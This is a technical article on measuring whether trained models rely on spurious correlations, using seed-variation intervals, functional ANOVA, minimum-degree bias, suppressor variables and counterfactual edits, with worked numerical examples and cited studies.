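All these intervals describe one trained network. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed, which changes the initial weights or the order of the examples, can produce nearly the same standard score but a very different gap. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on the sentence pairs of MNLI, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on MNLI's held-out pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested the networks on HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. Accuracy on pairs that swap subject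 and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Varying only the last stage of training can understate how much results differ between networks. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared pairs of BERT networks on the HANS examples where the shared-words shortcut gives the wrong answer. Two networks that started from the same pretrained model gave the same answer 88.3% of the time, compared with 81.9% for two that started from separately pretrained models.

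Stronger correlations in the training data can lower worst-group accuracy further. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training on the usual Waterbirds data gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%, with a spread of 1.5 points. When no training images conflicted with the correlation, the accuracy fell to 46.4% and the spread rose to 6.9 points.

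To make a claim about a training method, a tester should therefore train several networks and average their gaps. If five networks have gaps of 9, 12, 15, 16 and 18 points, the mean is 14 and the 95% interval is roughly 9.6 to 18.4. Adding test images would not narrow this interval much, because most of the variation comes from training. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) show the same limit for comparisons between two methods in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. If each method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, a difference of about one point between single networks is unreliable however large the test set is. They estimated seed variation from medical datasets with only a few hundred examples, and they expect it to be smaller on larger datasets.

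In the chest X-ray experiment by Makar and colleagues, the AUC of the ordinarily trained network fell by 0.09 when sex stopped predicting pneumonia. The standard errors of the two scores over five runs were 0.063 and 0.066. If those errors were independent, the drop would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The weighted network's AUC fell by 0.17, with a standard error of only about 0.02. Calculating the difference within each run would give better estimates of the standard errors of both drops, since each run supplies both scores.

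Repeated training doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises studies of language models that report only the variation between runs on a fixed set of questions, because another equally good set could give a different result. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) accounts for both sources of uncertainty with a bootstrap. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the test patients, keeping the number of patients in each combination of outcome and group fixed, and scored five trained models on each resample. They used the middle 95% of all the scores as the interval. For worst-group performance, they identified the worst group separately in each resample, because it can change from one resample to the next.

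## What the gap shows about interactions between features

A tester cannot tell from the gap alone whether a model combines features, even though a decorrelated test changes only how features combine. The gap can be large for a model with no interactions and zero for a model that depends entirely on one. The tester also needs an exact definition of an interaction and some other measurements.

### Main effects and interactions

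The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits a function of several features into a constant, main effects that each depend on one feature, and interactions. For two features,

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

With more features, there is one term for every subset of them. An additive function has nothing beyond the constant and the main effects.

If the features are independent, each term comes from averages:

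f₀ = E[f]

f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair bits and f is 1 only when both bits are 1. Then f₀, the mean of f, is 0.25. Each main effect is 0.25 when its bit is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0. The interaction is 0.25 when the bits match and −0.25 when they differ. The two main effects and the interaction each have a variance of 0.0625, and these variances sum to the variance of f, 0.1875.

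The variances add up because the terms are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two of them averages zero. The product of two main effects averages zero because each main effect averages zero and, for independent features, the average of a product is the product of the averages. The interaction averages zero at every fixed value of x₁, so its product with any function of x₁ also averages zero.

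The argument for the main effects fails when the features are dependent. If x₁ and x₂ have mean zero, unit variance and correlation r, the main effects of x₁ + x₂ are x₁ and x₂. Their product has mean r, so the variance of the sum is 2 + 2r, rather than the 2 it would be if the features were uncorrelated.

The averaging formulas also fail when inputs are correlated. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, apply them to a linear function of two normal variables with correlation r. For x₁ + x₂, the formulas give main effects of (1 + r)x₁ and (1 + r)x₂ and an "interaction" of −r(x₁ + x₂), although a sum has no interaction.

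Ferrere and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of its own features. The interaction f₁₂ must be orthogonal to any function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, but f₁ and f₂ may overlap, and so may f₁₂ and f₁₃. Under this condition, x₁ + x₂ has no interaction at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

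Each term is built from products of polynomials, one for each feature in the subset, divided by the joint density of those features. Averaging over the data multiplies by the same density, so the density cancels. This leaves an ordinary integral, which is zero because each polynomial integrates to zero. The proof covers continuous features in a bounded box where the joint density stays between two positive constants.

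The requirement on low densities is a strict form of the overlap condition. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) study categorical features when some combinations never occur. If two bits are never both 1, only three combinations remain, and a constant plus two main effects can reproduce any outputs on them. The AND of the two bits is then always 0 in the data, so it looks like a constant. If the bits are always equal, the data can't show whether a function uses the first or the second. A decorrelated test includes the missing combinations, where functions that agreed on the standard data can differ.

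### The mean-output test

Suppose a model computes an additive function:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

An additive model's average output is a constant c plus the averages of its single-feature terms, and each of those averages depends only on that feature's marginal distribution. The standard and decorrelated sets have the same marginals, so an additive model has the same mean output on both. If a model's mean output differs between the two sets, the model must contain an interaction between features.

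Removing the dependence between x₁ and x₂ changes the mean of a product term βx₁x₂ by β times their covariance. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ from features with mean zero, unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Its mean output is 0.4 on the standard set and 0 on the decorrelated set.

The test doesn't need correct labels, but the tester has to apply it to the right output. A logistic regression is additive in its log odds but not in its probabilities. For example, if the log odds are 1 + x₁ + x₂ and each bit is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the mean log odds are 1 whether the bits are independent or always equal. The mean probability, however, is 0.67 when the bits are independent and 0.61 when they are always equal. Running the test on probabilities would therefore suggest an interaction that isn't present in the log odds.

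If the tester makes the decorrelated set by shuffling each column of the standard set independently, an additive model's mean output stays the same apart from rounding. Few trained networks are exactly additive, so the size of the change matters more than whether there is one. The change may also come from extrapolation to combinations of feature values absent from the training data.

An unchanged mean output does not show that a model has no interactions between features. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂x₃, which is purely an interaction, and its inputs are fair bits with values 1 and −1, with x₃ independent of the other two. The mean output is 0 however strongly x₁ and x₂ are correlated, because x₃ is equally likely to make the product positive or negative.

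### A gap without an interaction

Suppose the correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂ and the model computes 2x₁, where both features have mean zero, unit variance and correlation r. The model's error is x₂ − x₁, so its mean squared error is

E[(x₂ − x₁)²] = 2 − 2r

At a correlation of 0.95, the error is 0.1, and the model explains 97% of the variance in y. When the features are independent, the error is 2 and the model explains none of it. Neither the model nor the correct answer contains an interaction, and the model's mean output is 0 on both sets.

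The loss comes from two mistakes that cancel on the standard data. The model gives x₁ twice the weight it should have and gives x₂ none. In general, when both the model and the correct answer are additive, the error is also a sum, e₁(x₁) + e₂(x₂), and

mean squared error = E[e₁²] + E[e₂²] + 2E[e₁e₂]

The marginals fix the first two terms, so only the last one can change. Here it is −2r, but it can also have the opposite sign. For example, a model that always outputs 0 has learned nothing, and its errors of x₁ and x₂ add up instead of cancelling when the features are correlated. Its mean squared error therefore falls from 3.9 on the standard set to 2 on the decorrelated one.

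### A gap from a missed interaction

Suppose the correct answer is the product x₁x₂x₃ of three bits with values 1 and −1, and x₁ equals x₂ in 95% of training cases. When they are equal, their product is 1, so the answer is x₃. A model that outputs x₃ scores 95% on the standard test and 50% on independent bits, a gap of 45 points that arises because the model lacks an interaction. The table also includes the other combinations of model and correct answer.

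| Correct answer | Model's output | Does the model contain an interaction? | Standard test | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | x₃ | No | 95% | 50% |
| x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| x₃ | x₃ | No | 100% | 100% |
| x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | Yes | 95% | 50% |

The scores depend only on whether the model and the correct answer match, so they can't show which of the two contains the interaction. The mean output can't either, since it is 0 throughout.

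### Networks that learn the lowest-degree function

Some networks systematically tend to miss interactions. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained networks on every input in one part of a domain and tested them on the withheld part. The inputs were bits with values 1 and −1. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in its largest product. For independent fair bits, this sum is the functional ANOVA.

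Many functions can fit the training inputs and still disagree elsewhere. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network learn the one with the lowest degree profile, which lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree. They compare profiles from the highest degree down, stopping at the first difference. For example, if two bits are always equal in training, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ both fit the target x₁ + x₂. Both have degree one, but their squared coefficients add up to 2 and 4 respectively, so x₁ + x₂ has the lower profile. This tendency would therefore not produce the faulty model 2x₁.

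Their introductory example is a majority vote among three voters, where the first two never both vote −1 in training. The majority is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

At least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 in every training case, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always 0. Adding any multiple of it leaves the training outputs unchanged. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the three-way product and gives

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

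which has degree two instead of three. The table compares the functions.

| First two votes | Third vote | In training? | Majority | Lowest-degree function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Either | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| Both −1 | 1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| Both −1 | −1 | No | −1 | −3 |

If a positive output counts as a vote for 1, the lowest-degree function is wrong in one of the two unseen cases. If the six training combinations are equally common, the first two voters each vote 1 two-thirds of the time, and the wrongly predicted case makes up 5.6% of a decorrelated set with the same marginals. A network that learned the lowest-degree function would score 100% on the standard test and 94.4% on the decorrelated one. It would have learned two pairwise interactions that are absent from the true function and missed the true function's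 three-way interaction.

In another example, the product of three bits is always 1 in training, so each bit equals the product of the other two. The target x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ consists entirely of interactions, but on the training data it gives the same outputs as the additive function x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂.

### What the theorems and experiments cover

The evidence for this tendency differs between architectures.

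| Architecture | Evidence | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Random features model | Theorem | The lowest-degree function, in the limit |
| Diagonal linear network | Theorem for linear targets | Almost no weight on a bit that was fixed in training |
| Two-layer linear network | Theorem for linear targets | The same |
| Deeper linear networks | Conjecture and experiments | The same |
| Encoder-only Transformer | Experiments | A function very close to the lowest-degree one |
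| Network with four hidden layers | Experiments | A mixture that keeps some higher-degree terms |

A random features model has one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and training changes only the output weights. The theorem assumes that the target depends on a fixed number of bits while the total numbers of input bits and hidden units grow without limit. It also restricts the activation function. With d input bits, the average squared coefficient of a k-bit product in a random hidden unit shrinks in proportion to 1/dᵏ. The model therefore needs larger output weights to represent products of more bits. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, so it favours products of fewer bits.

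The theorems for linear networks concern a much simpler case. One bit is always 1 in training, so the network could use either that bit or its constant term. If the initial weights are small enough, it uses the constant term. The theorem for two-layer networks also requires the second layer to start with larger weights than the first.

No theorem covers Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In the main experiments, Abbe and colleagues used 15-bit inputs, trained on all the permitted ones and averaged ten runs. The Transformers' coefficients on the replaceable higher-degree products were close to zero.

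Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated several of these tasks in *Making Transformers Logical*. Their ordinary Transformer scored 100% on the seen inputs for both the two-bit product and the three-bit majority. On the unseen inputs, it scored 0% for the product and about 60% for the majority, close to the 0% and 50% that the lowest-degree functions would score.

The numerical outputs followed the lowest-degree functions less closely. For the target made of three pairwise products, the Transformer's mean squared error on the unseen inputs was 15.0, while the exact additive function would give 19.25. For the other two tasks, the Transformer's squared error was about 35% of what the exact lowest-degree functions would give, assuming a quarter of the test inputs were unseen, as they would be under uniform sampling.

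Ma and colleagues then added a mask to the network's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions. The mask's starting values, which training could adjust, favoured the combinations of bits that each task needs. Accuracy on the unseen inputs rose to 100% for both tasks. A randomly initialised mask with the same number of parameters gave no such improvement, so the gain came from the information in the starting values. Choosing those values requires already knowing which bits interact, which limits the method's use.

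The results for unseen combinations don't directly apply to the earlier example, where x₁ and x₂ were equal in 95% of training cases. If they were always equal, x₃ would be the lowest-degree function that fits the data. Because they differed in the other 5%, only the full product fits every case. A network that outputs x₃ has not fitted those exceptions, perhaps because training stopped early, when networks have mostly learned simple statistics.

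### Exceptions

The preference for low degrees weakens under several conditions, even when the inputs are bits. Abbe and colleagues report that the random features model has no preference for degree one over degree two when its activation function squares its input. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, the preference is weaker than in the theorem. Large learning rates can also leave more of the higher-degree terms in place.

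The number of irrelevant bits also affects how closely a model recovers the true function. When the target was a product of four bits, one of them fixed in training, a Transformer that received only those four bits almost recovered the true function. The coefficient of the full product fell rapidly as the number of irrelevant bits increased.

The tendency also depends on the attention design. The main experiments let every position attend to every other. In a variant where each position attended only to earlier ones and had no explicit position information, the result depended on where the relevant bits were. The target was the product of two of 16 bits, with one of the two fixed at 1 during training. In six of eight arrangements, the coefficient of the true product was 0.15 or less. In the other two, it was 0.55 and 0.47, about halfway between the lowest-degree function and the true one.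 Restoring the position information brought all eight coefficients to 0.17 or less.

Features with more than two values can break the pattern altogether. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a Transformer on the product x₁x₂, where each input could be −1, 0 or 1 and at least one of the two was always 1. The lowest-degree function that fits is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The Transformer instead learned coefficients close to those of

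½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

which has degree four. The table evaluates the three functions on the unseen inputs.

| Unseen inputs | True product | Lowest-degree function | Degree-four function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and −1, in either order | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The degree-four function is closer to the true value in every row. Over the four unseen combinations, its mean squared error is 1.5, compared with 6.25 for the lowest-degree function. At a learning rate ten times lower, the Transformer's coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but its x₁x₂ term was again substantial.

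The tendency to learn low-degree functions persisted for other targets. When the correct answer was always 1 and one input was fixed in training, the Transformer learned a constant, even though the inputs took five different values. Pushkin and colleagues also proved that random features models find a function of the lowest possible degree for any real-valued inputs if the random weights are small enough and the activation function is a suitable polynomial. With weights of the usual size, these models can fail to do so even when the target is constant. One trained on a target of 1 with x₁ fixed at 1 converged to 0.4x₁ + 0.6 instead of the constant 1.

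A tester therefore can't assume that a network has learned the simplest function consistent with its training data, and must measure which interactions the network contains.

### Shuffling in blocks

Shuffling features in blocks keeps the dependence within each block but breaks it between blocks, so it can show which dependence the score relied on. If the shuffle could change an input's correct answer, the tester has to relabel that input.

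1. Divide the features into two blocks and shuffle one of them across examples. If the score barely changes, the model's performance didn't rely on dependence between the blocks.
2. If the score falls, split the blocks and shuffle the smaller pieces one at a time to narrow down the dependence responsible.
3. If every shuffle of two blocks leaves the score unchanged but full shuffling lowers it, try other divisions, since the first may have kept the important features together.

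In the three-bit example, the model that outputs x₃ still scores 95% when x₃ is shuffled against the other two bits, but only 50% when x₁ is shuffled against x₂ and x₃. The procedure correctly identifies the dependence between x₁ and x₂, but the model uses neither bit. Finding the dependence behind a gap therefore does not necessarily identify the features that the model combines.

To find those, the tester can look at the model's outputs without any labels. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, use a definition under which a feature has no interactions if the output is a function of that feature plus a function of all the others. The same applies to blocks. Let a and a′ be two sets of values for the first block, and b and b′ two for the second. If the blocks don't interact,

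f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′) = 0

for every choice of values. If the tester draws the four sets of values from four random examples, a quarter of the average square of this expression estimates the variance of the interaction between the blocks. For the model x₁x₂x₃, the expression is often 4 or −4 when one block is x₁ and the other is the remaining two bits, so it detects the interaction that the mean-output test missed.

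Herbinger and colleagues describe a related measure, the H-statistic. It is the share of the variance in a model's predictions that remains after subtracting the average effect of one feature and the average effect of all the others. They note that there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. Like the four-term expression, the H-statistic requires predictions for unrealistic combinations when features are correlated.

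Swapping single values can also be used to summarise the size of a network's interactions. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, replace one feature's value with the value from another example and take half the average squared change in output. They add the results for all features and divide by the output's variance. If the features are independent, this gives the average number of features in the ANOVA terms, weighted by each term's variance. It is 1 for an additive model and 3 for x₁x₂x₃.

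The figure loses this meaning when features are dependent. For x₁ + x₂ with unit variances and a correlation of 0.95, the two half-changes add up to 2, but the variance of the output is 3.9. Dividing 2 by 3.9 gives 0.51, which can't be an average number of features. Dividing instead by the variance on the decorrelated set, which is 2, gives the correct value of 1. Hahn and colleagues take a different approach and transform the features to be uncorrelated, which removes only linear dependence.

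### Comparing with additive and pairwise fits

A tester can then fit an additive function to the model's outputs, followed by one that also includes pairwise terms. If the additive function explains nearly all the variance, interactions contribute little. If only the pairwise function does, the model mainly combines features two at a time.

Ferrere and colleagues fitted functions of this kind to several trained models of categorical data. The table gives the share of variance that main effects alone explained.

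| Data | Model | Variance explained by main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Poker hands | Transformer | 0.3% |
| Positions in the game Connect-4 | Random forest | 45% |
| Results of the video game Dota 2 | Deep network | 36% |
| Black-and-white handwritten digits | Small neural network | 54% |

The low figure for poker makes sense because the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine. For the digits, where the output was the probability of a "3", adding interactions between nearby pixels raised the share to 86% with 10,000 terms. In a mushroom dataset, main effects explained almost everything.

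These figures describe the models on their original, correlated data, where an additive function can approximate an interaction. In the three-bit example, x₃ alone explains 81% of the variance in x₁x₂x₃ on the correlated data and none of it on independent bits. The tester should therefore fit the functions to the model's outputs on decorrelated inputs, where the ANOVA terms don't overlap.

Fitting the same kinds of function to the correct answers shows whether the task needs the interactions. There are four possible results:

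| Model's outputs | Correct answers | Likely cause of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Additive | Wrong main effects, as with 2x₁ |
| Additive | Need interactions | A missed interaction |
| Need interactions | Additive | An interaction that the task doesn't have |
| Need interactions | Need interactions | Different interactions, or wrong main effects |

This comparison applies most directly to numerical answers. For a classifier, the tester can fit the log odds, but the correct labels are categories, and whether they need interactions may depend on the scale used.

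### Pairwise models outside their training data

If unnecessary interactions make models fragile, restricting a model to main effects and pairwise interactions might help it on unfamiliar inputs. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested such a model in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, adding up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs. On a benchmark of 300 ordinary tabular datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models for regression and 7th of 32 for classification.

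The researchers then removed a connected region from the interior of each of 40 regression datasets and used it as the test set. A search algorithm chose regions that a simpler model predicted poorly from the remaining data. They compared the pairwise model with LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, on 22 of the datasets, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard for both models.

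Both models did worse on the removed regions, but the pairwise model's R², the share of variance explained, fell less on 18 of the 22 datasets. On average, it fell by 0.25 less, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.49. Two datasets, with differences of 2.1 and 1.2, contributed much of that average, and the median difference was 0.12.

This is weak evidence about decorrelated tests. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested regions of the input space that were missing from training and deliberately left out changes in correlation. A decorrelated test set can also include inputs from such regions, but a pairwise model can still rely on a correlated feature, as the model 2x₁ does with main effects alone. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of limiting interactions, because LightGBM predicts in steps while the pairwise model is smooth, and smoothness could explain the pairwise model's advantage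 in regions without training data. Comparing a neural network with and without higher-order interactions would isolate that effect better, but the study's out-of-distribution test included no neural network.

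## Deciding whether a gap comes from a spurious correlation

A model can lose accuracy on a decorrelated test even if it is optimal for its training data. Funke and colleagues show this with two signals, s₁ and s₂, that have a correlation of 0.8 in training. The model estimates both signals from noisy measurements, x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂. The best linear estimator for the training data explains 91.9% of the signals' variance at the training correlation but only 87.6% when the correlation is zero.

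Take signals with a variance of 1 and noise with a variance of 0.1. The sum and the difference of the signals are uncorrelated, so the model can estimate each separately. It multiplies each measured value by the share of its variance that comes from the signals:

- For the sum, the share is 3.6 / 3.8 = 0.947.
- For the difference, the share is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667.

Half the estimated sum plus half the estimated difference gives

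ŝ₁ = 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂

The second measurement gets some weight because s₂ is usually close to s₁, so x₂ helps to average out the noise in x₁. With a and b for the two weights and r for the correlation in the test data, the mean squared error is

(1 − a)² + b² − 2(1 − a)br + 0.1(a² + b²)

This comes to 0.081 when r is 0.8 and 0.124 when r is 0, which matches the published percentages. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but with signals of variance 1 the model would then explain 99.0% of the variance in training. To produce the published weights and percentages, the noise must have a tenth of the signals' variance.

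A linear model refitted to uncorrelated signals would ignore x₂, estimate s₁ as 0.91x₁ and explain 90.9% of the variance. About 1 point of the original model's 4.3-point gap is therefore unavoidable for any model, because x₂ no longer helps to estimate s₁. The other 3.3 points come from the weight that the original model still puts on x₂.

Funke and colleagues found that the drop was largest with strong correlations and intermediate noise. Repeating the calculation at other noise levels shows the same pattern.

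| Noise variance | Original model, correlation 0.8 | Original model, correlation 0 | Refitted model, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 13.9% | 4.2% | 9.1% |

With very little noise, the model hardly needs the other measurement. With a lot of noise, neither measurement is much use.

### When using a correlation is legitimate

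Relying on a correlation makes sense if it will persist where people use the model and the direct evidence is incomplete. Zuo and Wang tested this on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., which they predicted from four weather measurements. Ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 35.08. A method that accepts only features with a stable relationship to the outcome found none, so it always predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. Zuo and Wang's method, which chooses features for each day from a summary of that day's weather, had an error of 33.78. A model that adjusted every coefficient to the day did better, at 30.37. On census incomes, their method barely improved on ordinary regression.

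Unlabelled data may not reveal whether a correlation still holds. In Zuo and Wang's example of a proxy that stands in for a hidden cause, extra noise in either the cause or the proxy can change the observed inputs in exactly the same way. With extra noise of variance 4, a model that uses the proxy has an error of 2.5 in both cases. A model without the proxy has an error of 6 if the hidden cause became noisier, but 2 if the proxy did. Only labels or knowledge of the setting can show which model to prefer.

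An attribute can also be part of the evidence. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, point out that heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. A model that ignored age would misread some electrocardiograms.

Some uses of a correlation are unacceptable even if they raise accuracy. Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women in a hospital's X-ray collection have pneumonia, and a faint shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A man with the shadow has a 63% chance of pneumonia, and a woman with it has a 31% chance. The most accurate rule flags the man and clears the woman, so it misses every woman with pneumonia whose only sign is that shadow. Doctors do consider prevalence, but this difference might only reflect which patients the hospital chose to X-ray. Funke and colleagues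 give a simpler reason to exclude some correlations, that a person's race or gender should not affect certain decisions.

Makar and D'Amour discuss a fairness criterion called separation, which requires predictions to have the same distribution for men and women with the same true label. This rules out the shadow rule. Under their assumptions, a model that meets the criterion also has constant risk when the link between sex and pneumonia changes, because its average loss for each true label is the same for both sexes. A different criterion, which requires equal predictions for men and women overall, conflicts with constant risk.

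*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that uses a film's genre to predict a reviewer's verdict. A gap can show that the model depends on genre, but not whether that dependence is reasonable.

### Shortcuts that add no information

Networks also learn shortcuts they don't need. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies tasks in which a stable feature determines the label perfectly. The best predictor for the training data needs only that feature, but ordinary training can still produce a model that uses a shortcut.

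The paper links this to a preference for large margins. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. A shortcut can widen the margin for the many examples where it agrees with the label, even if the model would classify them correctly without it. Using the stable feature alone gives every example the same margin. Training methods that encourage uniform margins reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks without using attribute labels.

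The background is useful evidence when a bird is half hidden but adds none when the bird is in plain view, so a gap on clear pictures is harder to justify.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable improves predictions although it has no relationship with the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example in which the label z is 1 or −1 and the model receives

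x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here η is a disturbance unrelated to the label. The feature x₂ alone does not help predict z, but x₁ − x₂ equals z. Similarly, a model might use the background brightness in a photograph to correct for the light falling on a bird.

Suppose η is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The model that subtracts x₂ is right 100% of the time. If a tester shuffles x₂, the model subtracts the wrong disturbance and its accuracy falls to 76%. A model that uses only x₁ gets 84%. Of the 24 points lost, 16 come from losing the information in x₂ and 8 come from the noise that the subtraction now adds. No feature has a spurious correlation with the label. Shuffling broke the dependence between x₁ and x₂, and a test that only made x₂ independent of the label would have changed nothing.

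Wilming and colleagues also consider two inputs that share only part of their noise. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a noise correlation of 0.8, their formulas give x₂ a permutation importance of 0.51, compared with 1.91 for x₁. A tester who finds a feature with nonzero importance can check whether it is related to the label at all. If it isn't, the model is probably using it to correct another feature.

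### Feature contamination

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that learn background features even though these have no correlation with the label and don't help to predict it. The paper analyses a task with core features, whose sign matches the label, and background features, which are positive whatever the label. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

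During training, many units come to respond mainly to one class. Only examples that activate a unit change its incoming weights. These examples contain positive background features as well as core features, so the unit's weights on both grow. In a linear network, the two classes push the background weights in opposite directions and the effects cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove both results for two-layer networks.

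Learned background features do no harm until their distribution changes. Suppose a unit adds a core signal of 1 to a background signal of 0.5 and outputs 1.5. If the background signal becomes −1, the unit outputs 0, even though the core signal hasn't changed. In the researchers' shifted data, all the background features are negative. The network's loss is close to zero on standard data but stays high on the shifted data.

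A decorrelated test would not reveal this problem, because background and label were already independent and the test keeps the background's marginal distribution. A test that also changes the marginals might reveal it. Water backgrounds are more common in the published Waterbirds test set than in the training set, so this problem could in principle lower the score there.

The evidence from large networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to copy the internal features of CLIP, a model that performs well on changed images. The copies did about as well as CLIP on standard images, but on five shifted versions of the photograph collection ImageNet they closed only about half of the average robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Any spurious correlations in CLIP's features should have affected the copies and the original similarly, so something else must explain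 the remaining difference. The evidence that contamination is the cause comes mainly from measurements of how selectively units respond and from visualisations. In one visualisation, a network trained on images with red borders unrelated to the label had learned features with visibly different colours.

### Why a missing gap is weak evidence

A decorrelated test can miss any attribute that the tester didn't list. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to search for cues in online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The search found cues for six of the eight demographic identities that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". It also found three kinds of cue that weren't on the annotators' list, including derogatory language and frequent use of "you". The search can't represent cues such as topic or style, because each cue must be a short program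 that returns true or false.

Balancing a test set can leave much of the correlation in place if the attribute labels contain errors. Suppose 90% of birds appear on their usual background, but the recorded background is wrong for one image in ten. If a tester balances the set using the recorded backgrounds, about 74% of the birds will still be on their usual background. A classifier that uses only the background then scores 74% instead of 50%, and its gap shrinks from 40 points to 16.

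A difference in difficulty can also cancel the effect of a spurious correlation. Suppose conflicting images are easier than aligned ones, perhaps because pale gulls stand out against dark forest. A reference model gets 85% of aligned and 95% of conflicting images right, so its gap is −10 points. Another model gets 90% of both right and has no gap, because the background raises its accuracy on aligned images by 5 points and lowers it on conflicting ones by 5. Comparing accuracy also misses effects that change only the model's confidence.

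The gap formula implies that a weak training correlation makes the gap small, no matter how strongly the model depends on the attribute. If 50% of the standard images are aligned and the marginals are even, the standard set is decorrelated and every model's gap is zero.

Networks can still respond to backgrounds in that situation. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks on bird images with different correlations between bird type and background, then showed them land and water scenes without birds. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the real bird images and measured how many of the scenes also passed.

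| Aligned training images | Scenes accepted as birds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 70% | 74.2% |
| 90% | 74.4% |

The standard deviation over four runs was 12 to 13 points, so the increase is uncertain. The figure for 50% is more striking, because the networks accepted only 15% to 23% of images from three unrelated collections. They had apparently learned something about the backgrounds even with no correlation to exploit. Showing that backgrounds changed how they labelled actual birds would need a different test.

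### Changing only the attribute in the same input

The most direct follow-up test is to edit the attribute and leave the rest of the input alone, for example by moving the same bird from water to land. Veitch and colleagues call a model counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of attribute values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with attribute z. Any change in the output shows that the attribute affects this model's prediction for this input.

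Ravuru and Srivastava applied the idea to the language models BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each cue as follows:

1. Check that the cue is correlated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.
2. Check that the model predicts that label more often when the cue is present but the label is wrong.
3. Ask a language model to remove the cue without changing the correct answer.
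4. Confirm with a program that the cue is gone, and with another language model that the answer still holds.
5. Measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

A strong correlation between a cue and a label is poor evidence that a particular model depends on the cue. Of ten correlated cues, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pairing multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. In film reviews, the researchers edited out 13 correlated cues across two datasets and found no reliance on any of them. These cues were sentiment words, and the edits preserved the sentiment of the review.

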